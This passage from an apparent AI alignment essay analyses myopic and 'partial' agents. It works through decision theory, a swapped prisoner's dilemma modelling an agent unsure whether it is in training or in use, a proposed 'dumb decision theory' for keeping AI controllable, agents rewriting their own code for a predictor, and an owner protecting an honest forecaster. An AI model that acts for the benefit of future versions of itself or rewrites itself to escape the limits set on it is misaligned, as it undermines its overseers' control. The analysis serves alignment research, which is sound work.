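Not pressing is better if r is more than 0.55. In that case the agent acts as a farsighted agent would, even though it gives no weight to later rewards. A causal decision theorist would press, because the previous choice has already happened. So whether a myopic agent behaves myopically depends on its decision theory as well as on the rewards it counts.

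The same effect can occur even in a causal agent if it is uncertain which decision it is making. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma played by Alice and Bob. The table shows Alice's payoffs.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Alice defects | 2 | −1 |

Defecting is never worse for Alice and is better if Bob cooperates. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions, so that Alice gets the payoff she would have received if she had made Bob's choice and he had made hers. If exactly one of them defects, Alice is equally likely to get 2 or −1, which averages 0.5.

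| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alice defects | 0.5 | −1 |

Cooperating is now better for Alice whatever Bob does, although she still cares only about her own payoff. Cooperating stays better as long as the chance of a swap exceeds one in three. An agent that can't tell whether it is in training or in use may likewise act for the benefit of a version of itself whose rewards it supposedly ignores.

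To prevent this, *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests looking for a "dumb decision theory". An agent using it would defect against copies of itself, take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, always think it knows which agent it is, and never turn itself into a different kind of agent or build one. Causal decision theory meets most of these requirements but fails the last, since a causal agent will rewrite itself if a future predictor is going to examine its code. Absolute myopia would remove that motive if the reward came only in later episodes, but not if the prediction and the reward both came in the current one. One reader was alarmed by the idea of controlling AI systems by keeping them selectively stupid. The reply was that the agent need not be stupid by its own standards, since it could see agents that cooperate as giving up utility for nothing.

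### Partial parts that a full agent would keep

In all these designs, the whole agent is partial and has at best a limited reason to stay that way. A full agent can have a much better reason to keep one of its parts partial.

Suppose the owner of the firm in the first worked example optimizes through every channel but relies on a forecaster, either an employee or a component of the owner's software, to estimate demand. An accurate forecaster reports that the price will be 6 minus sales, so the owner sells 2 units and earns 6. A forecaster that used the effects of its reports to be right as often as possible might say that nobody will pay anything. The owner would then sell nothing and earn nothing, so no sale would prove the forecast wrong.

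The owner therefore wants a forecaster that ignores the effects of its reports. Replacing it with one that steers would leave the owner 6 worse off, so the owner would give up something to protect it from changes. Any successor the owner designed would also need accurate forecasts, so it would get a similar forecaster. Reflection favors partiality here because the owner judges the forecaster by a rule that counts every channel and still concludes that the forecaster should ignore some of them.

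This supports Demski's suggestion that full agents need partial parts, but only where accuracy serves the agent's goals. Bob would want to make an exception for his belief that he can jump the chasm, because confidence would help him jump it. The owner may also use consequences to decide which questions the forecaster should work on, as long as those consequences don't influence the answers.

The forecaster may be as indifferent to its own future as the myopic agent that would accept a patch for a cent. It doesn't need a motive to preserve itself, because its owner wants to preserve it. An agent built around a consequence-invariant predictor like LawZero's could have the same motive to protect that predictor. But this doesn't make the agent as a whole any less willing to use its influence. The owner still considers how sales affect the price, and does so more successfully because the forecasts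 are honest.
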